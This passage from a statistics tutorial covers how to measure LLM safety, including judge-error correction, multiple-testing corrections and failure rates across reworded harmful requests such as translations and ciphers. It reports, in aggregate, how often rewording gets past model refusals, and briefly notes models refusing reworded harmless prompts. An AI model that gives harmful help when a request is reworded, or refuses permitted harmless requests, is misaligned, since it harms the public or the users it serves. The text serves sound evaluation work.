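$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\hat s_0(1-\hat s_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{\hat s_1(1-\hat s_1)}{m_1}}{(\hat s_1+\hat s_0-1)^2}$$

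Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 independent responses from each model, and people label 200 others from each, finding 20 unsafe and 180 safe. The corrected gap between A and B is zero, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Even with unlimited judge labels, the standard error couldn't fall below 2.3 points.

That is a disappointing return, since the 200 human labels per model would give a standard error of 3.0 points without any judge. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, makes better use of them. It starts from the unsafe rate in the human-labelled sample, $\bar y$, and adjusts it according to how the judge's rate on the large sample differs from its rate on the small one:

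$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}} - \hat p_{\text{small}})$$

If the small sample happens to contain too many unsafe answers, the judge will probably flag too many there as well, and the second term corrects for this. PPI++, a refined version, chooses the weight $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

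| Method | Expected gap, B minus A (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, A's error rates used for both | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | 0 | 2.9 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 0 | 2.0 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.0 |

The second row shows the danger of checking the judge on only one model to save money. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the proportion of unsafe answers differs between the test and the human-labelled sample, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly unsafe. But estimating the error rates once and reusing them, as this result seems to allow, can make matters worse if the errors also depend on which model wrote the response, as in this row.

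*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example from a biology test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, where $s_1 + s_0 - 1$ was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

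Separate human labels for each model helped only partly. The Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are poor or clearly differ between models.

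Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI++ to nine common tests, and in simulations their false positive rates stayed close to 5%. One demonstration uses 860 student essays on four topics. The average score of six judges agreed well with a sample of human ratings (a kappa of 0.66), and a test on the judges' scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.0002. Correcting the test with 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and a test on their scores gave a p-value of 0.47. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of human-rated essays, 5.0% of the corrected tests were significant.

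The correction works only if the researchers choose the responses for human labelling at random and haven't already used them to improve the judge's instructions. For a paired comparison, people must label both models' responses to the same prompts. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per condition and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human labels. At a squared correlation of 0.4, adding the judge's labels is equivalent to having roughly one and a half times as many human labels. In the worked case, the squared correlations are 0.72 for A and 0.56 for B, and the 200 human labels are equivalent to about 500 for A and 370 for B.

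The package can't yet combine this correction with repeated runs, and neither the package nor the variance formula above allows for several wordings per request. A cluster bootstrap can do both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points, with GPT-5.4 as the judge of similarity. Each of the 10,000 repetitions drew 82 papers with replacement, drew a new sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited number of human-labelled pairs (the judge was correct on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others), and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. For A and B, each repetition would draw 200 requests with replacement, keeping all the labels for each request, and draw new judge error rates for each model.

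The reviewing study assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every type of pair, but its human-labelled sample contained no pairs of human-written reviews. A safety study makes a similar assumption if people label only responses to the original English wording. A judge may well miss more harm in a cipher or a Chinese translation, so a comparison between wordings needs human labels for responses to each one.

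## Testing many differences at once

Safety studies usually run more than one test. Even with accurate labels and the right standard error, each test has about a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. Zhou and colleagues studied five models and four rewordings, which allows 20 comparisons with the original English wording. If none of the 20 differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Breaking the results down by ten harm categories would raise the number of tests to 200, and testing refusals as well as unsafe answers would raise it to 400.

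Public rankings allow even more comparisons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers 54 models on its benchmark for chemical weapons misuse. That makes 54 × 53 / 2 = 1,431 pairs. If all 54 models were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 72 significant differences on average.

The invented study has the same problem on a small scale, because the researchers can test the gap between A and B separately in each wording. Suppose the 120 disagreements are spread over the wordings like this:

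| Wording | Only A unsafe | Only B unsafe | Gap (points) | McNemar p-value (chi-square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 6 | 5.0 | 0.033 |
| Second | 20 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.003 |
| Third | 12 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 17 | 8 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Fifth | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.32 |

Each request appears only once within a wording, so these tests don't need clustering. But there are five of them, and two have p-values below 0.05.

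### Four corrections on ten p-values

A correction applies to a family of tests, the set over which researchers want to limit false findings. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when there are none. If no difference is real, every significant result is false and the two rates are equal. The false discovery rate can be lower when some differences are real, because one false positive alongside 50 correct findings counts as a family-wise error but makes up only about 2% of the significant results.

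Suppose researchers compare an old and a new version of a model in ten harm categories and get the p-values in the table below. Seven are under 0.05 without correction.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
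| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Significant | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

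The **Bonferroni** correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, the threshold is 0.005, and two results pass it. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated.

**Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the fourth is above its threshold, so three results are significant. The family-wise error rate still can't exceed 5%. Suppose $m_0$ of the differences are not real. When the method first wrongly declares one of them significant, at least $m_0$ p-values remain, counting that one, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ p-values is that small is at most 5%.

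**Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate instead. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times i/10$, finds the largest p-value that passes, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This works because it keeps the estimated share of false results at or below 5%. With a cut-off of 0.024, ten tests with no real differences would produce 0.24 results below it on average. The study has six, so the estimated false share is 4%. Moving the cut-off to 0.041 gives 0.41 out of seven, or 5.9%, which is over the limit.

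**Benjamini-Yekutieli** divides those thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/10$, which is about 2.93. Its guarantee holds for any correlation between the tests, while the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independence or a form of positive dependence. With these stricter thresholds, two results here are significant.

Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni and gives the same protection, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values alone. But Bonferroni extends more easily to confidence intervals. Five 99% intervals, one per wording, have at least a 95% chance of all containing their true gaps. For the second wording, the interval for the gap between A and B widens from 2.7–12.3 points to 1.2–13.8. The second wording is also the only one whose result remains significant under any of the four methods.

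Holm is the right correction for a confirmatory claim, such as "the new version gives more unsafe answers about weapons", because a single false positive would make the claim wrong. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a screen that picks categories for further testing, because a false lead results in some extra testing, whereas with Holm the researchers would have dropped three of the six leads.

Researchers should choose a correction method before seeing the results, because the methods can disagree about which differences are significant. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, the second smallest of six p-values was 0.011. After correction it is 0.033 under Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.055 under Holm, so it is significant at the 0.05 level only under Benjamini-Hochberg. The methods differ more when most results are strong. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations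 between benchmarks, and 33 were significant without correction. All 33 remained significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but only 26 did under Holm.

### What correlation between tests does

Tests in a safety study are usually correlated because they use the same requests or the same models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering 400 shared questions, and tested all six pairs of models in each. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests.

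Mandujano Reyes links the lower figure to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores on the same questions, but the more basic reason is that the pairs share models. If model 1 has a lucky run, it looks better than models 2, 3 and 4 at once. For four models with equal variances, the theoretical chance of at least one false positive is about 20%, whatever the correlation between their scores. Sharing models also makes false positives cluster. Six tests still produce 0.3 of them per study on average, but more studies have none and more have several than if the tests were independent.

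Bonferroni ignores this overlap and can therefore be stricter than necessary, although in this simulation it was close to the target, with a family-wise error rate of 4.2%. A permutation test on the largest statistic takes the overlap from the data. For the five wordings of A and B, it works like this:

1. For each request, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels of A and B in all five wordings together.
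2. Calculate the five gaps, each divided by its standard error, and record the largest, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Declare a wording's observed gap significant if it is larger, in standard errors, than 95% of the recorded maximums.

Swapping whole requests keeps the correlation between wordings intact. Swapping each prompt separately would destroy it and give a threshold close to Bonferroni's.

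The permutation test helps more when the tests are more strongly correlated. With five independent tests, or with Bonferroni, a gap must exceed about 2.6 standard errors. If the test statistics follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. It falls to about 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9, and to the usual 1.96 when the five tests are identical. The correlation for A and B is about 0.5, so the permutation test would hardly change the result. It is more useful when a study scores the same responses in ten similar ways.

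Corrections for multiple tests also require enough permutations. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how predictably language models' preferences respond when an option is made better or worse. They ran 100 tests per model, each with 200 random shuffles. The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is about 0.005, and Bonferroni would have required 0.0005. They used Benjamini-Hochberg, which can work with this limit if at least ten of the 100 tests reach the minimum. About 95% of their tests were significant, so the limit made no difference, but in a study with only two or three real effects, no test could have passed.

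Negative correlations are the reason to consider Benjamini-Yekutieli. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models through conversations in which a user presses for a false statement, a document the model shouldn't write, or approval of a bad plan. Parikh tested whether developers differed on each of 17 behaviours, such as naming the user's feelings or citing the model's own rules. Some behaviours exclude others, since a model can't both hold its position and give it up, and 65 of the 136 pairs of behaviours had negative correlations. Seven behaviours differed significantly between developers under Benjamini-Hochberg and six under Benjamini-Yekutieli. Safety labels can also exclude each other, because a response that the judge labels a refusal usually can't count as unsafe.

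### Omnibus tests and a comparison of six models

An omnibus test asks whether there are any differences at all among several models. Cochran's Q is one for yes-or-no labels. Repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the equivalent for scores. It removes each question's average difficulty, then compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation that is left:

$$F = \frac{MS_{\text{model}}}{MS_{\text{residual}}}$$

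In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, this test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, as it should.

Like a significant Q, a significant F doesn't show which models differ. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2% and a significant analysis of variance. That result is unsurprising given such a wide range, and it doesn't identify which of the 190 pairs of models differ.

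Pairwise tests need their own correction even when the omnibus test is significant. Suppose five models are equally good and a sixth is far worse. The omnibus test will nearly always be significant because of the sixth model, and uncorrected tests among the other five will produce at least one false positive about 29% of the time. Tukey's test is the standard one for comparing all pairs when every model answers every question and the questions are independent. For six models, it requires a difference of 2.85 standard errors, compared with 2.94 for Bonferroni. Mandujano Reyes warns that Tukey's guarantee becomes approximate with clustered or unbalanced data, and recommends Holm or Bonferroni for such data if an exact guarantee matters.

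The study then applies these methods to six open models of about 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Models next to each other in the ranking differed by at most 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the data don't show that any model is better than the one just below it.

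Pairing answers by question, which removes differences between questions, lowered the omnibus test's p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. It didn't change the number of pairs that differed significantly. A Friedman test, which is the same as Cochran's Q for right-or-wrong answers, also gave 0.0005.

Mandujano Reyes also reports a first mixed-effects regression that mistakenly included a random intercept for subject but none for the individual question. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, about the same as for unpaired data. Adding the question term lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple paired tests. Omitting the term lost as much precision as discarding nearly a third of the questions. The corrected regression confirmed two of the three surviving differences. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 and missed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, but by too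 small a gap to matter much.

### Comparing models in a public ranking

On Gray Swan's chemical misuse benchmark, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 2.3% chance against GPT-6.2 Sol. If the attempts were independent and unpaired, that difference would reach a p-value of 0.05 with about 1,700 attempts per model. The Bonferroni threshold for all 1,431 pairs is 0.000035, or 4.1 standard errors, and reaching it would take about 7,700 attempts per model.

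The threshold depends on how the reader chose the comparison. A company that had already narrowed its choice to these two models needs one test. A developer comparing its own model with every other model needs 53 tests. Someone who scans the table for striking gaps is choosing from all 1,431 pairs.

When many models are compared, the lowest estimated failure rate is more likely to be too low than too high. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, people tried to break 24 models, and GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate of successful attempts, 0.3%. A repeat of the contest would probably give Terra a slightly higher rate. How much higher depends on how close the other models' true rates are to Terra's and how many attempts each model received.

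A composite score reduces the number of tests. Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into one index for 56 models, so each pair needs one test instead of five. That still leaves 1,540 pairs, and a difference in the index doesn't show which kind of request caused it.

### Choosing the family

No theorem determines which tests belong in a family, and the choice can decide the result. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user disputes a correct answer. They moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the user's objection to the original question. One small model then gave in 19 points more often, and another small model gave in 8 points less often. The p-value for the difference between these two shifts was 0.0059.

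| Family | Tests | Holm threshold for this result | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All tests of the instruction's position | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
| All tests in the main analysis | 41 | 0.0021 | No |

Gupta and colleagues adopt the family of six. They argue that a correction should cover separate claims, and that counting replications and control experiments would penalize researchers for checking their work. That is a good argument, and publishing all three versions lets readers who disagree use a different one. The result is only moderately strong, since it would fail a Bonferroni correction in any family of more than eight tests. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, it would pass even with all 41 tests included, because 17 other results have smaller p-values, which raises its threshold to 0.022.

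Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used 26 training runs to train small models to stop deferring to users' opinions. They treated all 166 tests in the paper as one family and applied Benjamini-Hochberg once, because in their view the false discovery rate describes the whole set of comparisons a paper reports. Seventy-seven results remained significant, all with p-values of 0.0228 or less. If the false discovery rate were at its limit of 5%, about four of the 77 would be false, with no indication of which.

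That is defensible, but a wide family isn't necessarily strict under Benjamini-Hochberg. Adding ten categories with p-values near zero to the earlier ten harm categories moves the p-value of 0.041 to 17th out of 20 and raises its threshold from 0.035 to 0.0425. It becomes significant, although nothing about that category has changed. With Holm, the added tests would not change the results for the original ten. Pooling many obvious effects with doubtful ones in a Benjamini-Hochberg correction can therefore make the doubtful ones significant.

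All 166 tests were also one-sided, so a change for the worse could never be significant, even when one training method raised the rate at which a model changed its answers under pressure by 24 points. With a different prompt, the same method produced a "significant improvement" because the model gave one answer to everything and so never changed its answer. Mytsyk and colleagues mark that result as a failure, but a correction for multiple tests would not have identified it as one.

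*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* takes the opposite approach in its comparison of ChatGPT's website with direct access to the underlying model. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to a set of primary tests, such as the effects of access method and web search on accuracy, and reports uncorrected p-values for the rest, which it calls exploratory. The exploratory tests include those run separately on each of its two benchmarks. Leaving these uncorrected is reasonable only if they aren't presented as main findings, but the introduction lists a significant difference in accuracy on one benchmark, SafetyBench, among the paper's findings.

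*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) handles multiple testing better by separating its confirmatory tests, whose hypotheses were registered beforehand, from its exploratory ones. It treats the three registered hypotheses for each model as a small family and applies a Holm correction. The 42 exploratory tests form one family with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. This family pools tests from three models because its size is meant to match the number of claims in the paper.

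Ajayi and colleagues used a separate family of tests for each model, which suits conclusions about individual models. It suits a claim like "at least one of our 16 models shows this effect" less well, because a false positive for any of the 16 could make that claim wrong. A workable rule is to write down the sentence that will appear in the abstract, then include in the family every test that could have led to a sentence of that kind. For "A is less safe than B in at least one wording", the family would include the tests for all five wordings. If the researchers had planned in advance to base their conclusion on the original wording alone, its p-value of 0.033 would need no correction.

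### Choices made after seeing the data

A paper may include far fewer tests than the researchers could have reported, and a correction for multiple testing can't account for tests that nobody recorded. Researchers may drop a wording that "didn't work", try a second judge, move the cut-off for a harmful score from 3 to 4, or look at weapons requests separately. Zhang's experiment with judge instructions showed that a researcher who tries several judges has many chances to find a difference. Researchers can make these choices without intending to mislead, because each one may seem sensible once they have seen the data.

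A related mistake is to conclude that a gap differs between subgroups because it is significant in one and not in the other. The gap between A and B is significant in the original wording (p = 0.033) and not in the fifth (p = 0.32), but the two gaps differ by 2.5 points, and a paired test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.30. The gaps in the second and third wordings differ by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.0035. If that pair was picked after seeing the table because its difference was the widest, the p-value must be corrected for the ten possible pairs of wordings, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.035.

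Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before collecting the data. In Parikh's study, the first three scenarios helped shape the list of 17 behaviours, six of which differed between developers. Parikh then wrote six new scenarios, registered the predictions, and ran the models again. Four of the six differences reappeared after correction, and three of those four also met a stricter registered condition, which required the difference to appear within at least two scenarios separately. The two that did not reappear had original p-values below 0.001, small enough to pass all four corrections, so correcting the original results would not have singled them out.

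When new data are too expensive, researchers can split the requests at random, use one half to choose wordings and subgroups, and test those choices on the other half. All wordings of a request have to stay in the same half. Otherwise, the second half would contain paraphrases of requests in the first.

Some late choices don't affect the p-values. In one training run, Mytsyk and colleagues overrode their rule for selecting a model version because it had picked one that gave the same answer whatever the user's opinion. They reported choosing an earlier version by hand after looking at accuracy on validation questions. The test questions were separate, so this choice did not directly inflate the test results, but it weakened the claim that the method needs no correct answers, since measuring accuracy requires them.

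### Repeated looks at growing data

Repeating the same test as the data arrive also raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose researchers compare A and B after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 requests and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. If the models are equally safe, the researchers will wrongly find a difference 14% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, this rises to 19%, and if they keep testing indefinitely, they are certain to find a difference eventually.

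Clinical trials have the same problem, and statisticians have developed stopping rules for them. Pocock's rule uses the same stricter p-value threshold at every look at the data, about 0.016 for five looks. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.041 by the final look, so a study that runs to the end loses little statistical power. Both rules require researchers to plan the number of looks in advance. Other methods, often called "always valid", allow any number of looks but give wider confidence intervals.

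In regular monitoring, the model may really change between tests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most models' results barely changed from early October to early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A 20-point jump is hard to explain by chance, even among many comparisons, though a change of two or three points somewhere among dozens of results would be expected even if no model had changed. The simplest protection against false alarms is to rerun the prompts when a test finds a significant difference. If responses vary independently between runs, two false alarms in a row at the 0.05 threshold happen only about once in 400 cases, or once in 800 if both must point in the same direction. But a rerun repeats any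 error caused by the judge or the choice of prompts.

### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians think that researchers should usually report every comparison without correction. Their most practical objection is that corrections increase false negatives. In safety testing, overlooking a wording that gets past a model's refusals may be worse than investigating one that doesn't. They also find it odd to treat evidence about models A and B as weaker because the same paper compared models C and D. The null hypothesis behind the family-wise error rate, that no difference in the family is real, is often implausible for models with different training.

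Correcting for multiple tests can make a product look safer. Suppose a developer tests whether an update has raised the unsafe rate in any of 20 categories. With the Bonferroni correction, a category needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to count as worse, instead of 0.05, so the developer can more easily report "no significant increase". Correction also made an unwelcome result non-significant in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), where seven of 16 results were significant before the Holm correction and six after it. The one that lost significance was a negative control, a case where the method was supposed to find nothing. The paper correctly notes that a non-significant result after correction does not show equivalence.

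Readers rarely see all of a paper's results with equal emphasis. If a paper tests 20 wordings and its abstract mentions only the two with small p-values, the uncorrected p-values overstate the evidence because those two results were selected from 20. The estimated effects are also likely to be too large, for the same reason that the best score in a ranking is likely to be too high. Publishing all 20 estimates with intervals helps, but it doesn't correct for the selection in the abstract.

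Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration by pulling each wording's estimated gap towards the average, and it doesn't require deciding how many tests to count. In the earlier estimates for A and B, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4, and chance adds a variance of about 3 to each observed gap. Pooling therefore leaves each gap at $4/(4+3)$, or 57%, of its original distance from the 4-point average. The largest gap falls from 7.5 to 6.0 points and the smallest rises from 0.5 to 2.0.

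Partial pooling works best with many similar comparisons. With only five wordings, the amount of pooling depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of 2 points. Pooling also makes a wording that is far more dangerous than the others look less dangerous than it is. It doesn't guarantee any particular family-wise error rate, so a regulator who needs a fixed limit on false positives will still want the Holm correction.

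For safety work, the best compromise is usually to screen with Benjamini-Hochberg or no correction, then test the few interesting results on new requests with Holm. The first stage catches most real problems, and the second provides p-values that don't depend on the search.

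## Worst-wording and any-wording failure rates

An average over wordings can't show how often someone would get harmful help by rephrasing a refused request. A model that fails on 10% of prompts might fail on the same 10% of requests in every wording, or on half of all requests in one wording out of five.

### Two ways of taking the maximum

Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the model's answer to request $i$ in wording $j$ is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests, the two worst-case measures are

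$$\text{worst-wording rate} = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{ij}, \qquad \text{any-wording rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j x_{ij}$$

The worst-wording rate is the unsafe rate under the most dangerous wording. It applies to an attacker who knows which wording works best and uses it for every request. The any-wording rate is the share of requests that draw an unsafe answer under at least one tested wording. It applies to an attacker who tries them all. The any-wording rate is never below the worst-wording rate, which is never below the average rate across wordings.

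Suppose the 40 joint failures of A and B fall on eight requests that both models fail in every wording. A then fails at least once on 56 requests: those eight, the eight that only A fails in every wording, and the 40 that it fails in one wording. A fourth invented model, D, fails on 26 requests in all five wordings and never fails on the others.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over wordings | 12% | 8% | 13% |
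| Worst wording | 14% | 9.5% | 13% |
| Any wording | 28% | 16% | 13% |

Model D is the least safe on average but the safest by the any-wording rate. Although a randomly chosen prompt is most likely to get harmful help from D, an attacker who keeps rewording each request can get D to help with fewer of them than A or B.

The any-wording rate is easy to analyse because each request has one yes-or-no result, which leaves no clustering to correct. Wilson's interval (22% to 35% for A) and McNemar's test both apply directly. On 48 requests A fails at least once and B never does, and on 24 the reverse is true. The gap is 12 points (interval 3.9 to 20.1, p = 0.005). The evidence is stronger than for the average gap (p = 0.034) because a request that fails in all five wordings counts here no more than one that fails once.

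### Five wordings of 370 requests

The study by Zhou and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ on real models. The averages below come from their published rates for each wording.

| Model | Original | Average | Worst wording | Any wording | Any minus worst, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 5.4 (3.2 to 7.3) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 3.3 (1.6 to 5.1) |
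| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 12.9 (9.5 to 15.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4 (3.0 to 7.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 5.1 (3.0 to 6.8) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks in the middle on the average and worst-wording failure rates but has the highest any-wording rate. It fails under at least one wording on only ten more requests than DeepSeek-V3, a difference that could be chance. It fails on 27 more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would give a p-value of 0.02 even in an unpaired test, although Flash is less safe on average.

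No single rewording explains these results. Zhou and colleagues ran exact McNemar tests on all 20 comparisons with the original English, and six remained significant after Holm's correction. In five of these, the rewording reduced unsafe answers. In the sixth, the Chinese translation for GPT-4o-mini, 24 answers changed from safe to unsafe and two changed from unsafe to safe.

They acknowledge that these tests had little power. The median test had 26 discordant pairs, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the pairs split about 78 to 22 or more unevenly. That figure matches an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. At the strictest threshold Holm's method applies to 20 tests, the split must be about 85 to 15. The 14 non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that those rewordings are harmless.

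The any-wording failure rate was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points above the rate for the worst single wording. All five intervals exclude zero, but this means little by itself because the difference can't be negative and is positive if even one request passes in the worst wording but fails in another. The size of the difference is the more important result. Between 5% and 13% of requests were safe in the original wording and unsafe in another.

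Giving a model five chances to fail would raise this kind of rate even if wording had no effect, so the team also sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. The text of the answers often changed, but no request went from safe to unsafe in either model (0 of 370, with an upper limit of 1.0%). Random variation between runs therefore doesn't explain the extra failures in those two models. The control didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most extra failures, and didn't test higher temperatures.

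The control also can't detect judging mistakes that occur only in some wordings, and these false alarms add up in the any-wording rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, independently in each wording, it will flag at least one answer for 9.6% of requests whose five answers are all safe. Here a human annotator labelled 185 responses and agreed well with the judge in English, Chinese and mixed text, with a kappa of 0.81 or more on unsafe answers in each. Having people read one flagged response for every flagged request would be a more direct safeguard. For model A, they would read 56 responses, plus a few more where the first is a false alarm.

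Some rewordings had also lost part of the harmful intent. Leaving those out lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-wording rate only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The models were also inconsistent on harmless prompts from XSTest, refusing at least one rewording of 6% to 18% of them after answering the original.

### More wordings, higher rates

Adding a wording can raise the any-wording rate but never lower it. Averaged over all possible choices of wordings, model A's rate is 12% with one wording, 16% with two, 20% with three, 24% with four and 28% with all five. Model B reaches 16% only with all five. If one study tested A in two wordings and another tested B in five, they could both report 16%, although A is less safe. Models should therefore be compared on the same set of wordings, and any-wording rates should be published with the number of wordings tested.

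Zhou and colleagues report a similar curve. Testing one wording finds on average 53% of the requests that fail in any of the five, testing two finds 73%, three finds 85% and four finds 93%. The curve has to reach 100% at five because the five wordings define the total. The fifth wording still adds 7% of that total, so a sixth would probably find more failures. Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, and a more varied set might have found more still. Zhou and colleagues rightly describe the curve as a property of this set of wordings, so their recommendation to plan for roughly three is harder to justify for any other set.

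### Why the worst wording looks worse than it is

The worst-wording rate tends to be overestimated because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a model has a true unsafe rate of 10% in each of five wordings, and a study measures each rate on 200 requests. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five estimates will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the measured worst-wording rate will average about 12.5%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic when all wordings share the same requests, it will average about 11.7%.

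A's worst wording, at 14%, could easily be such a case. If all five wordings were equally dangerous, the highest of their five rates would average about 13.6%, given how strongly A's results correlate across wordings. Cochran's Q test on A's five rates gives a p-value of 0.37, so the data don't show that the second wording is more dangerous to use on A than the others.

The same bias that affects public rankings also makes the safest of several defences or system prompts look safer than it is. Choosing and measuring on the same data is enough to cause this bias, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it occurs even though the model never learns from the test data.

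The ordinary bootstrap doesn't fix this, and can make it worse. In the example with five true rates of 10%, each observed rate already contains sampling error, and resampling the requests adds the same amount again. The highest rate in a resample is then about 13.5% on average, so the percentile interval is centred even further from the truth than the estimate is. The bootstrap fails here because the theory that justifies it requires a smooth function, and the maximum isn't smooth where the highest rates are tied. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) treats the absolute value of an average near zero as the simplest case of the same failure. For the largest of several proportions, *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals had less than their nominal coverage in small and moderate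 samples. *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals* (2026) found coverage well below the nominal level when two or more options were nearly tied.

This probably affects the intervals of Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini has one clearly worst wording, and its interval for "any minus worst" is almost symmetrical around the estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash has three wordings tied at 15.1%, and its interval extends 2.4 points below the estimate but only 1.6 above it. In each resample, one of the tied wordings fails more often by chance, which raises the worst-wording rate and shrinks the difference. The correct intervals for the four models with close ties are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

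### Splitting the requests and widening the intervals

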